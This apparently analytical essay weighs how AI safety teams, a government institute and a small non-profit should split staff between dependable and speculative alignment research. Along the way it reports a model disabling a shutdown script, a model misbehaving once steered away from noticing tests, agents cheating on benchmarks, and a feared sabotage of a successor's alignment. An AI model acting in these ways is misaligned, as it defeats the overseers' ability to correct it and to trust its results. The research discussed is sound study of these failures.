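A company with nine good products and one bad one has had a good year, but a safety organisation that succeeds in reducing nine small risks may also achieve less than one that succeeds in reducing a single large risk. Suppose an AI system could fail in ten independent ways, nine with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and one with a 20 percent chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 27 percent. Halving all nine small risks lowers it to 24 percent, while halving the large one lowers it to 18 percent.

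In practice nobody has the list of ten. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It added tests for the behaviour only after seeing the failure. One of them is a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### How hard the problem may be

Speculative work is worth most if today's methods would not be enough even if carried out well. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, thinks this is quite possible. He grants in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models are mostly well aligned. But people can still read what these models did and see whether it was wrong, and they will lose that check once models do things too complex for them to follow.

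At the start of 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of three ways that training might give a model harmful aims. He put it at 5 to 10 percent for learning to predict text, 10 to 15 percent for reward training that happens to select a harmful character, and 20 to 25 percent for reward training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, in which gathering money and influence helps. He has since cut the first estimate to 1 to 5 percent. He still worries most about the long tasks, and the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence about them because developers have done little of that training so far. If the three dangers didn't overlap, his estimates, including the revised one, would add up to 31 to 45 percent.

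Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports large improvements during 2025 on automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. He thinks people need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take it over, rather than align superhuman systems directly, because they can still check work at that level. If he is right, core work on current models would achieve most of what is needed, and the speculative share should be smaller. But he agrees that nobody has solved alignment for systems whose actions people can't understand.

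A commenter under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that AI developers can fail many times and recover, just as engineers learn from bridges that fall down. He thought Anthropic should continue its work but that everyone else should do something else. Hubinger replied that a misaligned model could cause a disaster without seizing power itself, because companies will use it to help design its successor, and it could sabotage that research so that the successor shares its aims.

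The summer's incidents are evidence against relying on audits, which Leike had called the best measure available, though a very imperfect one. They are weaker evidence for Hubinger's larger worry, because people could recognise the behaviour as wrong once they looked at it, and he expects developers to cope with failures of that kind. The incidents therefore justify better testing more directly than a larger speculative share.

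### How soon very capable systems may come

A five-year research programme is worth little if the systems it is meant for arrive in three years. The commenter who disagreed with Hubinger expected AI to take 5 to 20 years to cross the range of human ability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind bases its plans on the view that the time left is plausibly rather short. Leike thinks an automated alignment researcher is already in sight.

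Specialists can badly misjudge even what AI agents can do now, so a director should use a wide range when forecasting what they will do in five years. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked twelve collaborators to predict how agents would handle open-ended research questions. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents resolved all but one of the technical obstacles. The collaborators also gave the agents a median 30 percent chance of writing an acceptable paper, and both papers failed.

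Expecting dangerous AI soon lowers the value of slow agendas in particular. A director who gives even odds that it is more than five years away should halve the weight of an agenda that takes five years, but she has no reason to cut a risky idea that takes three weeks. Nanda's team adds that if time is short, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, which is a reason to study those models. Someone who expects a very different kind of AI has more reason to fund basic science, though the team warns that it is hard to know which findings would carry over.

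Hubinger draws the opposite conclusion from the same forecasts. Automated researchers might need a long time to solve the hard problems, and companies in a race may not have that time at the end. Work that can't be done quickly should therefore start now, as Ord argued in 2014. Both conclusions can be right, because a forecast of short timelines is a reason to drop an agenda that can't finish in time and to hurry one that only just can.

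### What others fund, and what a team is good at

Researchers disagree about whether the field has too much speculative work or too little. Nanda's team expects curiosity-driven science to be over-represented, because many researchers find it the most appealing. The team thinks some of the field should do such work, though its members disagree about how much, and it would move the next researcher towards practical problems. Richard Ngo, who raised the objection about Newton and Darwin, believes that researchers in whole areas of the field don't even aspire to solve misalignment. The 2025 census puts the speculative share anywhere from 2 to 25 percent, which is too wide a range to settle the disagreement.

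A share can also be wrong because the speculative work is on the wrong problems. Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, distinguishes problems that decision-makers already recognise from those they don't. Companies will hold back a system until they have fixed a problem they recognise, so outsiders who help to fix it may mainly bring the release forward. Dai concludes that once decision-makers recognise a problem, researchers should move to one that is still unrecognised. Critics expect the unrecognised problems to become obvious as AI improves, and would rather have the answers ready by then.

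Dai's advice raises the share for neglected problems but is hard to apply with the available figures. The shallow review estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff work on *Other interpretability*, a category of miscellaneous approaches to understanding models. Under logarithmic returns, the next person is worth twice as much at 30 as at 60. A director who subtracts other people's effort from the ideal total can therefore be wrong by a factor of two before she judges the research itself.

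The right share also depends on a team's staff and equipment. Only a company can train its own unreleased models or, as Hubinger recommends, test them on records of how its researchers use them. Companies should therefore give speculative work a smaller share than other organisations do, but the difference is smaller than it may seem because much useful core work takes little computing. When Nanda's team investigated why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they read the model's written reasoning and changed the instructions. Gemini had been trying to finish its task, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. An outside group could have done this with very little computing.

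### Looking under the streetlight

People who want a larger speculative share often cite the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he dropped them elsewhere. Wentworth (2024) claims in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most safety researchers do the same, choosing easy problems and neglecting the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He mostly takes this as given and focuses on how it happened and what to do about it.

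The best recent example in his favour is the Claude Sonnet study that Nanda used to argue for simple methods. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to zero, but the model had also become better at noticing tests. When researchers steered it away from noticing them, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Anyone relying on the original tests would have thought the problem was gone. Leike agrees that test awareness has some effect but thinks it is small compared with the real improvement in 2025.

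The usual reply is that work without feedback rarely progresses. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activity from simpler parts. The team measured how accurate the reconstructions were, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable, and in six months the team learned little about whether the tool would do what it had hoped. It learned much more by testing the tool on practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that detectors built from the simpler parts would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. The team then gave the method lower priority. This is one team's account of its own mistake, but without such tasks the team might have continued for years.

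A measurable task can also replace the goal it stands for. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now", which would do well on a test but miss a careful liar. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in practice, researchers who say they are pursuing both understanding and a better score put the score first.

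Hubinger's approach is to make important but hard-to-study problems testable by building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a known fault, and seeing which techniques find or remove it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* likens them to the fruit flies that biologists study. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can test questions about hidden motives early. Nanda's team is warier of these models because they may have quirks that real systems don't share, and it wants a stronger case for any project that uses them.

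Early testability should therefore affect how a director funds an agenda more than whether she funds it. If an agenda can be tested early, it can compete with core work on its merits. Otherwise it needs the reserved share, and its researchers should first try to find a test. Nanda's team limits most explorations to, ideally, two weeks, which would usually be too short to find one.

### What automated researchers can do

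AI agents now do some kinds of research better than people, which changes what people should work on. The strongest evidence comes from an August study of ten well-known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 to each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received scores on three to five benchmarks and shared its result with the other agents. If any benchmark did not improve, the total score was zero.

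The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' methods overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

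Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was not quite fair. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was inflated by luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a better score by chance. None of these became a reported result.

The agents didn't explore much. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one published approach, and agents with a wider range of ideas didn't score better. In two extra runs, a judge rejected proposals that weren't original enough. In open-ended audits, the winning method then did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. Requiring some originality in an automated programme might be worthwhile, but two runs with opposite results aren't enough to show how much to require.

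Other work from 2026 reaches the same conclusion about measurable problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery and political bias. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) found that agents also outperformed people at research on how to supervise a strong model with a weaker one. Each of these problems has a score that the agent can use to check whether it is improving.

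Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without such a score in July. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data has changed, and gave each to an agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, and more money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

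The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They came up with starting ideas much like the authors' own, but then abandoned the best ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Reviews by other AI systems found many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

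Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and had already answered the question in their own way. But a second model, running in different software, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. For now, the dividing line seems to be whether the work has a score, which roughly matches the division between core and speculative research.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that it will be hard to hand agents tasks in which human judgement is itself unreliable, because training an agent to please human judges teaches it to make the mistakes they miss. One such task is dividing resources between research directions, so a director can't safely ask an agent what share to give speculative work. They also warn that papers by copies of one model may share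 the same errors, as overlapping agendas can.

Leike is less worried. He says judgement takes up only a very small part of his team's time, so automating the engineering would speed up research enormously even if agents never acquire good taste. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. Who is right depends on how much of the work is judgement. Instant engineering would make research up to ten times faster if judgement is a tenth of the work, but at most twice as fast if it is half. Speculative work probably involves a larger share of judgement, so it would speed up less.

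### Move now or wait for better tools

Suppose a speculative project would take a team three years at today's speed, and in two years better tools will make the team three times as fast. If the team starts now, it does two-thirds of the work before the tools arrive and finishes four months after that. If it waits for the tools, it finishes three years from now. Waiting delays the result by eight months but frees the team for other work for two years, which looks worthwhile unless the deadline falls in those eight months. If the tools never arrive, the team that waited finishes two years later than if it had started now.

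Hubinger gives two reasons to work on the hard problems now instead of waiting for automated researchers, and this calculation leaves out both. People who have never worked on those problems won't know what to ask an automated researcher to do, or whether it is doing the work well. The automated researcher must also be trustworthy, which may require solving some of the problems first.

A safety organisation could sensibly postpone the parts of speculative agendas that are mostly engineering and move people now to the parts that agents do badly. Chen and colleagues describe the most useful of these, which is choosing and building tests for failures that have no benchmark. Agents can't improve without something to measure against, but once people have built the tests, agents can search for methods. A researcher who turns a vague worry into a reliable test converts speculative work into work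 that agents can do for $4 an hour.

Whether the whole speculative share should rise depends on how the tools help. If they triple everyone's productivity on core work, the best split doesn't change under logarithmic returns, because the gain is the same however many people do that work. If the agents work as extra researchers, the effect resembles another organisation entering the field. With the illustrative weights of 7:2:1, the best split of 100 people is 70-20-10, but it becomes 52-32-16 if agents supply the equivalent of another 60 core researchers almost free. The August study looks more like the second case, at least for finding methods.

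### Three organisations, one set of assumptions

The same calculation gives very different answers for a company's safety team, a government institute and a small non-profit. To keep the numbers manageable, core and adjacent work count together here as dependable work. The assumptions are guesses and easy to replace:

- The rest of the field has 600 people, 80 on speculative work and 520 on dependable work. These are the rounded census figures by chance of success, with the people nobody could sort counted as dependable.
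- There is a 30 percent chance that the problem is hard, meaning that only speculative work can solve it. Otherwise only dependable work matters. Hubinger's figures suggest 30 percent or more, and the commenter's view suggests much less.
- There is a 50 percent chance that speculative results arrive in time to be useful.
- Returns are logarithmic, and each doubling of the people on the kind of work that turns out to matter adds the same amount to the chance of success.
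- The company has 100 safety researchers, who get half as much again done on dependable work as other people because of their models and computing.
- The institute has 50 staff, who are twice as productive as others at testing models, and pays for 60 outside researchers with £9 million of grants a year. The non-profit has ten people. Neither the grant holders nor the non-profit have a special advantage.

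Speculative work then has a weight of 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, against 0.7 for dependable work. The field as a whole should put about 18 percent of its people on speculative work. That is 106 of the 600 people, instead of 80. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the best number of speculative researchers for each organisation.

| Assumption changed | Company, of 100 staff | Institute's grants, of 60 researchers | Non-profit, of 10 staff |
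|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 54 | 10 |
| Chance that the problem is hard: 20% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Chance that the problem is hard: 40% | 52 | 60 | 10 |
| Chance of arriving in time: 30% | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Chance of arriving in time: 80% | 54 | 60 | 10 |
| Agents add the equivalent of 300 dependable researchers to the field | 48 | 60 | 10 |
| 40 people elsewhere switch to speculative work | 0 | 14 | 0 |

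The answers vary widely because each organisation is small relative to the field, so a modest change in the estimates can make one kind of work the better choice for nearly all its staff. Nobody knows, to within 10 percentage points, how likely the problem is to be hard, so a director shouldn't adopt the share in any single cell of the table. She can look for one that does tolerably well in every row.

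### A safety team inside a leading AI company

Any share from 10 to 20 percent works in this way for the company. In every row, the company loses at most about a tenth of what the 100 people could have added to the chance of success. But a company that chose 52 percent and found the problem was easy would have moved half its staff away from the work it does best.

A range therefore suits the company better than an exact split. The company should apply the range to both people and computing power, and fix it for about five years, since Chao and Kavadias's model favours radical work only over long commitments. Staff will still have to help in emergencies, and the company should then write down the conditions for their return, as Anthropic did for the engineers it moved in 2026.

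The company should review the range early if any of these things happen:

- An audit misses a severe failure that people can't explain afterwards, which would be evidence that the problem is hard. This should raise the range.
- Agents match its own staff on most dependable projects for a few months in a row. This should also raise it.
- Outside groups get comparable access to new models. With no advantage at dependable work, the company's best share in the middle case would be 44 percent instead of 13, because others could do more of that work.
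- Its advantage grows. If its people became twice as productive as outsiders at dependable work, the best share would fall to zero, and the bottom of the range would be enough.

### A government institute

The institute's own staff should do little speculative work, because they are one of the few groups with the access and independence to test new models. In the middle case, the calculation assigns all 50 of them to testing. Even with a 40 percent chance that the problem is hard, it assigns only about 18 to speculative work.

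The grants can be split differently because outside researchers have no special access to lose. If two-thirds of the grants, covering 40 of the 60 researchers, go to speculative work, the programme loses at most about 11 percent of what it could add in any row of the table. The institute could set a minimum of half the grant money for speculative work and expect to reach two-thirds. It should be able to carry money over to avoid funding weak projects in a poor year, provided it publishes how much it has carried over and for how long.

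The separate budget also protects the speculative work from the testers' deadlines. A minister who wants a new model tested by Friday can take staff off other duties, but can't easily take back a grant that a university has signed. But government budgets are less secure from year to year, so the institute should promise three to five years of funding at the start where its rules permit.

The speculative share should fall if another large funder starts paying for the same agendas, or if two funding rounds in a row attract too few proposals that outside reviewers consider competent. If the testers keep finding failures that no grant holder has a method for, the institute should change which speculative agendas it funds before it changes how many.

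### A ten-person non-profit

By this calculation, ten people should all do speculative work if they think the chance that the problem is hard is above about 24 percent, and otherwise none of them should. In the middle case, the next person adds about 40 percent more on speculative work than on dependable work, and adding all ten doesn't remove that difference. A 10 percent rule would assign one person to speculative work, with no colleague to check it.

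Wrongly choosing dependable work loses more than wrongly choosing speculative work. If all ten choose speculative work and the chance of a hard problem is 20 percent, they lose about a quarter of what they could have added. If they choose dependable work and the chance is 40 percent, they lose about half. A group that can't decide should therefore lean towards speculative work, unless its members are already good at something else. A team that has spent years building tests of AI models, and is more than 40 percent more productive at that than a newcomer, should carry on and reserve nothing for speculative work.

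If the ten do choose a speculative agenda, they need a date for judging it more than a ratio. They might commit to one agenda, or at most two, for three years, and write down at the start what result by the end of the first year would show that an agenda was failing. If they can't name such a result, they should spend the first year trying to make one possible, for example by building a model with a known fault. A funder would have to agree to the full three years.

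The group's decision is also the most sensitive to what others do. If about 26 people elsewhere moved from dependable to speculative work, the advantage that justified its choice would disappear. One new grant programme could cause a shift of that size, so the group should ask the main funders about their plans before it commits, and again each year. It should also reconsider if agents begin to pass the kind of test they failed in July, although by then a group that understands its problem well may be best placed to direct the agents.
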